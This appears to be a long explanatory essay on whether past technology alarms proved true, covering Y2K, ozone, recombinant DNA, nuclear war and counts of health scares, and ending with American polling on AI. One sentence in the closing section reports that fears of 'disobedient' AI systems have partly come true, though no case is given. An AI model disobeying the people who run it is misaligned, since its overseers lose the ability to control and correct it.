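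There is less evidence for the claim that television would make young people worse readers. On a long-running American test, the average reading score of 17-year-olds was 285 out of 500 in 1971 and 287 in 2012, after four decades of heavy viewing. The test uses fairly short passages, so it doesn't measure whether teenagers could still get through a long and difficult book. But the share of American 13-year-olds who read for fun almost every day fell from 35% in 1984 to 14% in 2023, and their average reading score dropped by seven points between 2012 and 2023. The internet may have contributed, but so did school closures during the pandemic.

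"Destroying the social order" is vague enough to fit almost any political change. algon33 concedes that the critics got many details wrong, and he thinks the benefits were worth the losses. He also leaves out the failed predictions, such as that the telephone would make people deaf. The critics he cites were therefore right that some habits would disappear, but usually wrong about how much damage this would do.

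He has a stronger point about values. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* presents evidence that people are less likely to think a technology corrupts the young if they have experience with it. Older critics may exaggerate a loss because they dislike change, while younger people may overlook one because they never had what was lost. When complaints about a medium stop, that doesn't show which group was right.

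Researchers can study social media without waiting for values to change, because they can ask the people who use it. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would want for giving up TikTok for four weeks. On average, the students wanted about $59 if other students stayed on it, but would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, give it up. Many apparently used TikTok mainly because everyone else did, and would have preferred to do without it.

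## How should a fear be judged if people acted on it and the harm never came?

Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might fail when the year changed. Hardly anything went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one. The same argument can arise whenever people act on a warning and no harm follows, because a warning that prevented harm can look the same as a false alarm. People who raised a false alarm can therefore claim that their precautions worked.

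The most direct test is to compare people who acted with people who did not. If the unprepared came to no harm, the danger was probably small, unless other people's precautions protected them too, as vaccinated neighbours protect an unvaccinated child from measles. Researchers can also look at what happened when people later dropped a precaution. If everyone shares the danger, researchers have to model what would have happened without the precautions, and a model is more convincing if it has already matched measurements. Near misses, including faults found in tests, are evidence that a disaster could have started, but they don't show how often it would have gone on to do its full damage.

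### The year-2000 bug

From the 1960s, programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits. In 1999 a computer could subtract 50 from 99 and find that someone born in 1950 was 49. A year later it would subtract 50 from 00 and get –50. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) traces the first published warning to the computer scientist Robert Bemer in 1971, but the problem attracted little attention outside computing until the mid-1990s.

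In December 1998, 56% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the Y2K bug and 34% expected it to cause major problems. A year later only 7% expected major problems, according to Gallup (1999), although the share who had stockpiled food and water or planned to had risen from 26% to 42%. The results depended heavily on how the question was worded. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000) reports that in a poll taken on 28 December 1999, 37% said major problems were at least somewhat likely in the United States, and 70% said so of other countries. Very few people expected economic collapse.

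Engineers found many real faults before 2000, some of which Thomas (2017) lists in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*. When a Swedish nuclear plant set its clocks forward, the computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. At a Chrysler factory, the same test disabled the security system, so nobody could get in or out. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. About a tenth of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle cards expiring in 2000.

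Some faults escaped the repairs. Most were trivial, such as a video shop's bill of $91,250 for a film wrongly listed as a century overdue, but one was serious. A hospital in Sheffield had not corrected a program that used a woman's age to estimate her chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. From January to May 2000, the hospital wrongly told about 150 pregnant women that they were at low risk. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two others had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*.

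The best argument that the Y2K danger was exaggerated comes from countries and firms that did little to prepare. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) points out that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that many small firms everywhere made no preparations, yet neither Italy nor these firms suffered much. Many organisations had also begun their 2000 financial year during 1999 without serious trouble. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted, and that organisations should have repaired only their most critical systems in advance and fixed the rest if they failed.

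Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, reached a similar view before the date change, without the benefit of hindsight. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) describes a survey of Cambridge University's systems, which ran everything from hospital equipment to student kitchens. None of the bugs found would have seriously affected the university's work, even if the university had ignored them until January. In July 1998, Anderson had put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5%, and he had earlier bought a secluded house with a well, partly as a precaution.

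But the unprepared were not a clean comparison group. The Conversation points out that they benefited from software patches that other people had paid for. In Anderson's survey, for example, suppliers had already delivered patches for all the university's major equipment that needed them. Late starters also had better tools. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with United Nations backing, the cost of repairing a line of code fell from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few cents. The centre found no significant difference in outcomes between early and late starters.

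Italy also acted on the fear. Figures from the centre that Thomas quotes put Italian spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion, or about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The comparison suggests that half the American effort might have been enough, but it can't show what would have happened with none.

Quiggin replies that if Italy could rely on other countries' work, Australia could have done so too. That is a good argument against Australia's spending, but waiting would not have worked if every country had done it. His policy of fixing systems after they failed also depended on someone noticing the failure. The Sheffield program kept producing plausible results, and staff thought they were seeing a different mix of women. Thousands of unrepaired programs could have made similar errors while continuing to run.

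The fear of physical breakdown has less support. It was largely about "embedded" chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and power stations. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of them would fail. Testing in the last months of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The earlier projection was at least 2,000 times too high. Many systems that did fail shut down safely, as the Swedish reactor had.

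Almost everyone who has judged the episode had a stake in it. The Senate committee and the international centre had promoted the efforts they assessed, Thomas had led the accounting firm Deloitte's international work on the bug, and Quiggin had published sceptical articles in 1999. Managers also had reasons to overspend, since they risked a lawsuit if they skipped repairs and something broke, and could claim that even unnecessary repairs had worked.

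The repairs probably averted widespread errors in banking, payroll and other record-keeping, where engineers had found the same fault in one system after another. The fear that power grids and essential services would collapse was almost certainly overblown. It is much less certain how much of the money was wasted, partly because nobody knows the total spent. The Senate committee put American spending at about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates range from about $200 billion to $500 billion.

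In a 2024 YouGov poll of Americans aged 30 and over, 68% called the Y2K bug an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources, while 14% called it a serious problem that people had managed effectively. In a poll on 28 December 1999, however, 59% had called the warnings a necessary precaution. Many people seem to have changed their minds because January was uneventful, although it would also have been uneventful if the repairs had worked.

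### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. With less ozone, more of that radiation would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that they drift up unchanged into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules because it emerges from each reaction cycle unchanged and can react again.

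The public heard about this from newspapers that autumn, and many people stopped buying aerosols. American sales fell sharply, and by some accounts CFC use in spray cans had dropped by more than half before a federal ban took effect in 1978. A recession may have contributed, but manufacturers also began advertising cans without CFCs, which suggests that customers cared. The fear came from scientists, but the public acted on it more than ten years before anyone showed that the ozone layer was badly damaged.

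Consumers could not solve the problem alone, because the use of CFCs in refrigerators, foams and solvents kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Molina and Rowland had predicted that chlorine would destroy ozone, but nobody had foreseen a hole over Antarctica, where ice clouds greatly speed up the reactions. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) is therefore only partly right to describe the loss as predicted. Aircraft measurements in 1987 tied the hole to chlorine from CFCs. That September governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required cutting CFCs by only about half. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

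All countries share the same atmosphere, so researchers have to use models rather than compare countries that banned CFCs with countries that didn't. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA and other institutions simulated a world in which emissions kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes. A United Nations estimate, quoted by AI Impacts, is that a 10% loss of ozone would cause 300,000 extra cases of the more common skin cancers and 4,500 of melanoma, the most dangerous kind.

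The later figures depend on the assumption that nobody would have acted for decades, even as people began to get sunburned within minutes. A late ban is more realistic and would have prevented some of the damage. But the chemistry in such models is well tested. The models reproduce the ozone hole that scientists measured, and they correctly predicted that ozone would begin to recover slowly once chlorine levels fell.

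After 2012, monitoring stations found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The gas's decline in the atmosphere slowed, as expected, then sped up again after the emissions dropped. The ban had evidently been reducing the gas.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay about failed predictions of doom, lists CFCs among the problems that "the normal operation of industry" was able to solve. Companies invented the substitutes, but they had little reason to without regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on alternatives around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and increased it again when they seemed likely. The essay acknowledges that wealthy countries made many of the improvements compulsory.

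People averted most of the harm they had feared from CFCs. This is one of the best-supported conclusions about any public fear, though the exact number of cancers prevented is far less certain. Some damage occurred anyway, and the ozone over Antarctica will probably not return to its 1980 level until the 2060s.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and insert it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. They usually put the gene into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. He dropped the plan after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer. In 1974 he and other leading scientists called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments.

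About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed rules in June 1976.

That summer the dispute reached Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who warned that scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster, held two crowded public hearings. The city council stopped such work for several months and appointed a board of residents, none of them a specialist in the technique. The board questioned experts on both sides and in January 1977 recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with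 a few extra safeguards.

The hearings are good evidence of alarm in one city, but not across the country. The scientists doing the work were also the first to worry, so this was not an independent warning from lay people.

Researchers later tested the danger by inserting the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other researchers found that the laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut. The NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

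The years after the rules were relaxed are more informative than the quiet years under strict rules. Thousands of laboratories took up the technique, and companies grew modified bacteria in huge tanks to make insulin and other drugs. If ordinary gene-splicing had been likely to start epidemics, relaxing the rules should have led to some, but no known epidemic has come from it.

Defenders of Asilomar can fairly reply that the NIH relaxed its rules selectively. It still required special precautions for work with dangerous microbes or genes for potent toxins, so the safety record does not show that those experiments would have been harmless without the precautions. The early caution also gave researchers time to develop weakened strains and run the tests that justified relaxing the rules. Some scientists disagreed, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 call for a halt but later said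 the whole effort had been a mistake.

We can be fairly confident that the fear that routine recombinant DNA work would cause an epidemic was overblown. That does not make the 1974 halt foolish, since it was short and nobody had yet done the experiments that later made the danger look small. This judgment does not cover later work in which scientists deliberately made viruses more transmissible, which raises a different danger.

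### Nuclear war

People feared that modern weapons would destroy civilisation even before the atomic bomb. Palladium quotes the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who said in 1932 that European civilisation would be "wiped out" in the next war, chiefly by aircraft. Bombers did destroy large parts of many cities, but civilisation survived. After 1945 people feared that nuclear weapons would destroy it. This fear was strong during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and again in the early 1980s, when roughly a million people marched for disarmament in New York and about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas.

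No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. But the fear was that nuclear war might happen, and 81 years without one is weaker evidence about the chance of it than it seems. If that chance is *p* each year and the years are independent, the probability of 81 years without a nuclear war is (1 – *p*)⁸¹.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
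| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 2% |

The record is therefore strong evidence against an average risk of 5% a year, but it is compatible with 1%, which most people would consider alarming. The record would be only about twice as likely if the risk were 0.1% as if it were 1%. The risk also varied, and a few very dangerous weeks may account for much of it. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and one in two.

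Near misses are more informative about how a war could have started:

- **October 1962:** American ships dropped small warning charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
- **November 1979:** A training programme made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack.
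- **September 1983:** A Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, although he could not be sure.
- **January 1995:** Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

Historians disagree about how close any of these incidents came to war. In 1979 officers checked other sensors and established within minutes that there were no missiles, so the incident can be read as a dangerous failure or as a sign that the safeguards worked. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited. Witnesses disagree about what happened on the submarine. But surviving such incidents does not show that they were safe. If ten such incidents had each had a 5% chance of leading to war, the world would still have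 had about a 60% chance of avoiding it.

The United States and the Soviet Union also acted on the fear of nuclear war. They set up a hotline in 1963, added locks to many weapons, and later cut their stockpiles deeply. These steps probably made an accidental war less likely, but nobody can measure by how much. Many strategists give more credit to deterrence, the expectation that any attack would bring a devastating reply. If they are right, leaders' fear of nuclear war helped to prevent one. The political scientist John Mueller argues instead that the major powers did not want to repeat the Second World War and would probably have kept the peace without nuclear weapons.

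A Palladium essay objects instead that people exaggerated what a nuclear war would do. In the 1980s scientists warned of a "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cause worldwide famine. The essay argues that smoke from oil fires in 1991 and Canadian forest fires in 2017 did not behave as the models had predicted. Those fires were much smaller than hundreds of burning cities, so they don't settle whether a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. The essay also accepts that a war could kill a hundred million people, which would justify most of the public's fear even if it is right about nuclear winter.

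The fear of nuclear war remains unresolved. We can be highly confident that the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 does not show that the danger was small. It is much harder to say whether precautions prevented a war, because there was only one Cold War, and no tested model can show how it would have gone without the hotline, the treaties or the fear.

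## What share of past alarms proved true?

A single case such as the Cold War can't show how often fears come true. Researchers have made two systematic counts of many cases, but the counts answer different questions, and neither gives the share of public fears that came true. The sociologist Allan Mazur judged that 18 of 31 American health alarms, or 58%, were valid, which makes false alarms look common. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics had complained of needless regulation and agreed with the critics about only four, which makes false alarms look rare.

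### Thirty-one health alarms

Mazur took his cases from a collection that Edward Lawless published in 1977. Lawless's team had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public, and chose 45 for detailed study. They wanted a representative set but had no fixed rule for selecting cases. They left out transport accidents, industrial fires, mine disasters and other dangers at work, and nearly everything to do with government security.

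Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) re-examined 31 of these cases, all health warnings from 1948 to 1971. They included DDT, thalidomide, fallout from nuclear tests, the contraceptive pill, fluoride in drinking water and the artificial sweetener cyclamate. RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), a notice for a talk by Mazur, adds asbestos, mercury pollution and the flavouring monosodium glutamate (MSG).

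He chose old cases so that he could judge each warning by what scientists had come to accept. Experts had often disagreed when an alarm was new, but by 2004 another 30 years of research had settled many of the disputes. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book, reports that he found 18 warnings valid and 13 mistaken.

With so few cases, chance could have moved the result a long way. Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval for a share *p* of *n* cases:

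(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 – *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* is 1.96.

For 18 out of 31, the interval runs from about 41% to 74%, so Mazur's count is compatible with most alarms being false and with nearly three-quarters being true. A fair coin would come up heads at least 18 times in 31 tosses about 24% of the time.

The formula treats the 31 cases as a random sample, but they weren't one. A scare that faded within a week was probably less likely to get into Lawless's collection. If most such scares were false, 58% is too high. Leaving out dangers at work probably had the opposite effect, because many of them, such as the dust that scarred miners' lungs, were real. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

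A warning could also count as "valid" even if it was wrong about the size of the danger. The pill does raise the risk of blood clots, for example, so a warning about clots was correct even if some women came away thinking the risk was far greater than it is. The share of alarms in which the harm was roughly as large as people feared may be lower than 58%.

### Could anyone have told the difference at the time?

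Mazur mainly looked for clues that would have helped a newspaper reader judge an alarm when it was new. The best clue was the warning's source. Warnings that emerged from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Isolated warnings were also true more often than those that appeared when the news was already full of other health scares.

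*Resources* quotes Mazur's finding that "hyped" warnings, which journalists or their sources had made unusual efforts to publicise, were no more or less likely to be valid than others. This suggests that a wave of frightening headlines is not good evidence of either danger or hysteria.

These clues come from even fewer cases than the 58% figure. Suppose scientists at recognised institutions had issued 15 of the 31 warnings and been right about 12, while everyone else had been right about six out of 16. The 95% intervals would be 55% to 93% for the scientists and 18% to 61% for the others, so the real difference could be very large or quite small. Mazur also tested the clues on the same cases he had searched to find them. The summary of his research grant on Grantome describes a plan to search the cases for "hallmarks" of true warnings. Anyone who tries enough hallmarks on 31 cases will find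 some that fit by luck, so a fair test would need a new set of alarms.

The clue about sources is also partly circular. Mazur used scientific consensus to decide which warnings were true, and a warning from an orthodox laboratory was more likely to rest on methods that other scientists would accept.

Mazur's clues can mislead, as they did with DDT, which did serious damage to birds. Rachel Carson's warning in *Silent Spring* (1962) made the pesticide notorious, but it looked doubtful by those clues. Carson had some scientific training but was writing as a journalist and citizen, and her book came out soon after the thalidomide disaster and a false alarm in 1959 about weedkiller on cranberries.

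Campaigners' arguments were not much of a guide to which fears would prove true either. *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (Mazur, 1996) compares the protests against fallout, mainly from the American left, with those against fluoridation, mainly from the right. Both groups said that leaders they distrusted were exposing whole populations, without their consent, to small doses of something known to be dangerous in large ones, and both worried particularly about cancer. The fallout protesters were right that it would cause cancer, but later research has not linked fluoridated water to the disease. Mazur still doesn't think the opponents of fluoridation were foolish. Health officials endorsed it in 1951, before they had finished their own ten-year trial, and he doubts that regulators would now approve it on the evidence available then.

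A new finding can be wrong even when it comes from a reputable scientific source. In *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017) took 156 studies that newspapers had reported, each linking a disease to a possible cause or biological marker, and compared them with meta-analyses, which combine all the studies of the same question. The meta-analyses confirmed 76 of the 156, or 49%. They confirmed 56% of the follow-up studies but only 34% of the first reports of a link.

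Few of these studies concerned technologies, so they don't directly test Mazur's figure. Some of the "unconfirmed" studies had found a real link but reported it as more than twice its actual size. Newspapers published 234 articles about 35 first reports that later research failed to confirm, but only four articles telling readers that such a claim had been refuted, so a false alarm can keep frightening people long after scientists have dropped it.

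### Eighty-eight complaints about needless regulation

Hansen and Tickner's count grew out of a European Environment Agency project on early warnings that governments had ignored. For the project's first volume, published in 2001, the editors also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases of alleged over-regulation by searching books, journals and websites and interviewing people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They checked each case against scientific reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization or, if there were none, by national agencies. If neither existed, they reviewed the research themselves.

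They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a compulsory label, and there is now at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. Public alarm alone did not count, and neither did a company's decision to withdraw a product.

Hansen and Tickner printed the full list in 2013, with a verdict on each case. The verdicts add up as follows.

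| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

A "real risk" could be much smaller than people had feared. American critics had called acid rain little or no threat to forests, crops, lakes or people. A federal assessment in 1996 found no known damage to most forests but did find damage to some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. Hansen and Tickner called the risk real because of that damage.

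The cases of alarm without regulation include both mistaken fears and real dangers, so a lack of regulation doesn't show whether an alarm was justified. The scare over the MMR vaccine was mistaken, and health agencies never acted on it. The category also includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that its maker stopped selling in the United States in 1974 after some users died of infections.

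Nitrites illustrate the difference between a trade-off and a false alarm. They protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, but they can also form chemicals that cause cancer. American regulators decided against a ban in the 1970s. Instead, they lowered the permitted level and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound to block the harmful reaction. Residual nitrite in cured meat later fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. The worry led to a cheap fix for a plausible problem, although one critic listed the episode among the greatest unfounded health scares.

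### The four that Hansen and Tickner accepted

The most expensive of the four false positives began in January 1976, when 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of swine flu and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Every new strain on record had led to a major epidemic, and health officials thought there was time to vaccinate the country before the next winter. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate all 200 million Americans.

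One scientific adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus reappeared, but officials thought distribution would then take too long. Two experiments suggested the virus was mild. In one, British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms. The vaccinations went ahead, and by mid-December about 40 million people had received the vaccine. By then doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people, so the government suspended the programme.

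Swine flu did not return that winter, even in countries that had vaccinated nobody, so the vaccine can't have stopped it. Hansen and Tickner still think it is "not at all obvious" that the decision was wrong given what scientists knew. A 10% chance of a repeat of the 1918 pandemic would have justified a great deal of spending, even though the money would have been wasted nine times out of ten.

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 American products that contained it had to carry a warning. Researchers later found that it causes cancer in rats through a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people, which nobody could have known in 1977.

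Food irradiation uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill insects and bacteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The agency approved few new uses until the 1980s. A World Health Organization review in 1981 found that food treated with moderate doses was safe to eat, and later reviews agreed. This is the only one of the four cases in which the public clearly stayed reluctant after the evidence no longer supported it. Irradiation is still uncommon, mainly because consumers resist it. Hansen and Tickner's verdict covers only people who eat the food, not workers who handle the equipment.

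The fourth case concerned southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that had destroyed much of the American maize crop in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected another disaster in 1971, so it decided that farmers should plant more maize. The blight came back but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

Two of the four were therefore fears of a disease rather than a technology. Scientists or officials raised the alarm in all four, so none shows what happens when ordinary people worry first.

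### Is four too low?

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but objected that the team had called many highly uncertain risks real. By his account, they treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, ambiguous correlations as proof of cause, and the failure to find a safe level of exposure as a sign of real danger. Criteria like these could classify even an imaginary risk as real, which would explain why the team found so few false positives. Greiner (2023), in *Regulatorisch falsch positive Entscheidungen*, a talk by a scientist at Germany's federal risk assessment institute, repeats the point and says that the true rate of false positives could be considerably higher.

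Some of the verdicts support Cox. Hansen and Tickner list MSG as a real risk, although controlled trials have not consistently reproduced the headaches and other symptoms that people blame on it. They also list homocysteine, a substance in the blood, as a real cause of clogged arteries, but large trials have since lowered it with vitamins, mostly without preventing heart attacks. Not every doubtful verdict favours regulation, however. They list "mad cow disease" as unsettled, although its human form had killed more than 150 people in Britain by 2007.

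The number of false positives could change most as the 32 unsettled cases are resolved. If all of them proved to be false positives, the total would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the list. That is an extreme assumption, since some were never regulated and others will probably prove to be real hazards. Mobile phones have come to look less likely to be harmful since 2013. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but are confident that there are few genuine false positives.

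Hansen and Tickner have better support for their narrower conclusion, that critics of regulation often called an alarm false without good evidence. The source cited for 28 of the 88 cases is an edition of the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997). The council, which has received money from industry, says it chose scares that had attracted wide attention and had ended. Hansen and Tickner agreed with the council on only two of the 28, saccharin and food irradiation, and judged six to be real risks, including asbestos in schools.

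### Why the two counts can't be combined

Mazur counted 13 mistaken warnings out of 31, or 42%, while four out of 88 is under 5%. The gap has little to do with how common false alarms are.

Mazur started from alarms regardless of what people later thought of them, while Hansen and Tickner started from alarms that somebody had already called false. Their list has no reason to include alarms that everyone agrees were right, such as thalidomide, or the many regulations that nobody disputes. Four in 88 is therefore the share of critics' complaints that passed a demanding test. It is not the share of regulations that were needless, and the other 84 cases were not necessarily true alarms.

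They also meant different things by "false". Mazur asked whether there had been a real threat to health. Hansen and Tickner asked whether a government had regulated something that almost certainly did not cause the suspected harm. Seven of the alleged false alarms on their list came from Mazur's book, and they accepted none of the seven as false. They rated mercury in fish and MSG as real risks and the cranberry scare as unsettled. Nobody had regulated Chemical Mace, a spray used by police, or laundry detergents. They classified the remaining two under trade-offs and narrow definitions.

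Adding the two lists' totals gives an unreliable figure of 17 false alarms in 119 cases, or 14%. At least ten subjects, including DDT, cyclamate and fluoridation, appear on both lists, and the lists use different definitions and different ways of choosing cases.

Applying either figure to a new technology would also be risky. Greiner explains why by comparing a regulator to a medical test. Suppose a regulator catches 99% of real risks and correctly clears 80% of harmless products. If 80% of the products it examines are dangerous, about 5% of its interventions will be needless. If only 10% are dangerous, about 65% of the same regulator's interventions will be needless. The share of alarms that prove true therefore depends on how common dangerous products are as well as on how good people are at spotting them. Many of the products in Mazur's study went on sale before the United States tightened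 its drug laws in 1962 and set up the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. Alarms about better-tested products may be false more often.

### The missing half of the table

A full account of past alarms needs the number of technologies in each of four groups: those that caused alarm and did serious harm, those that caused alarm but did no serious harm, those that did serious harm without causing alarm, and those that did neither.

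| | Serious harm | Little or no harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 18 (Mazur); 28 (Hansen and Tickner) | 13 (Mazur); 4 (Hansen and Tickner) |
| **No alarm** | Nobody has counted | Nobody has counted |

The other 56 of Hansen and Tickner's cases don't fit clearly into either column. The bottom row is empty, so neither count can show what share of dangerous technologies, or of harmless ones, people had worried about. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires both shares.

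The bottom left cell is for misses, and Mazur describes one from his own childhood. In 1944 doctors shrank his infected tonsils with X-rays. Thousands of children received this treatment, and decades later researchers found that it caused thyroid cancer. Shoe shops also used X-ray machines to check whether shoes fitted. There was already reason for caution, because by 1931, 18 of about 800 young women in New Jersey who had painted watch dials with radium had died after swallowing tiny amounts when they licked their brushes to a point. But doctors and parents did not connect those deaths with ordinary medical X-rays.

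The bottom right cell is for technologies that caused neither fear nor harm, such as the zip fastener. It is probably by far the largest, but examples are hard to find because people rarely document the absence of a scare.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but they did not count false negatives. For the agency's first volume, the editors deliberately collected only cases in which governments had ignored warnings. Even a complete count of those cases would belong in the top row, because an ignored warning is still an alarm.

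Some of the valid alarms in the top row, such as the one over thalidomide, also came only after the harm had begun. If many of Mazur's 18 valid warnings were like this, 58% overstates how well people have foreseen harm.

Both counts cover only health and the environment, which leaves out most of what people fear about technology. Nobody has made a similar count of fears about jobs, privacy, war or the effects of new media on children. Neither team measured how frightened ordinary people were, or separated out the fears that began with the public. Mazur's citizens' groups are the closest either count comes to ordinary people, and their alarms proved true less often than scientists' alarms, but organised campaigners are not typical members of the public.

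### Does a better dataset exist?

People who argue about AI have asked for a count of how many past alarms proved true, because sceptics often say that panics about new technology are always wrong. One proposal was to spend up to $20,000 on a spreadsheet of past claims that a technology would bring catastrophe. For each claim, researchers would record whether the people giving the warning were also building the technology, and whether their argument could have stood up to scrutiny at the time.

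No dataset that could be used to calculate this share appears to have been published by late 2026. Most existing collections chose their cases by whether the alarm was judged to be right. The American Council on Science and Health gathered scares that it considered unfounded, and the European Environment Agency gathered warnings that governments should have heeded. If the two were merged, the share of true alarms would only reflect how hard each organization had searched for cases.

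Dumas-Mallet and colleagues used a better method. They started with 4,723 studies, most of which no newspaper had mentioned, and then checked which ones had made the news. A researcher could do the same for technologies by listing, for example, every major type of product that went on sale between 1950 and 1980, and then searching old polls and newspapers for signs of fear. A separate group who had not seen those polls and newspapers could judge the harm. This would fill the bottom row and keep a scare from making the list just because it was famous.

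Some fears would still be hard to score. In the early 2000s, for instance, a few people warned that tiny self-copying machines might escape and consume the natural world, a scenario known as "grey goo". The disaster hasn't happened, but nobody has managed to build such machines, so the warning can't count as either a true alarm or a false one.

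## What do people fear about AI, and which fears can already be checked?

Unlike self-copying machines, AI is already in daily use, so some early fears about it can be checked against events. Fears about jobs, elections and disobedient systems have each come partly true, but the harm has not yet reached the scale people feared in any of these cases. Most Americans now expect more harm than good from AI, although the share who report any particular fear depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it.

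### What Americans tell pollsters

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent American surveys to find out how much the wording of the question matters. All five drew their respondents at random, unlike online polls that anyone can join, and in all five more people were negative about AI than positive. In the Pew Research Center's survey of June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option of being equally concerned and excited. In March, Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. The two questions differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that many people who choose a middle answer lean towards optimism.

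Americans have also become more negative about AI. Pew found about two concerned people for every excited one in 2021, and more than five by 2026. Part of the change could come from the question's wording, since the 2021 version began with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs".

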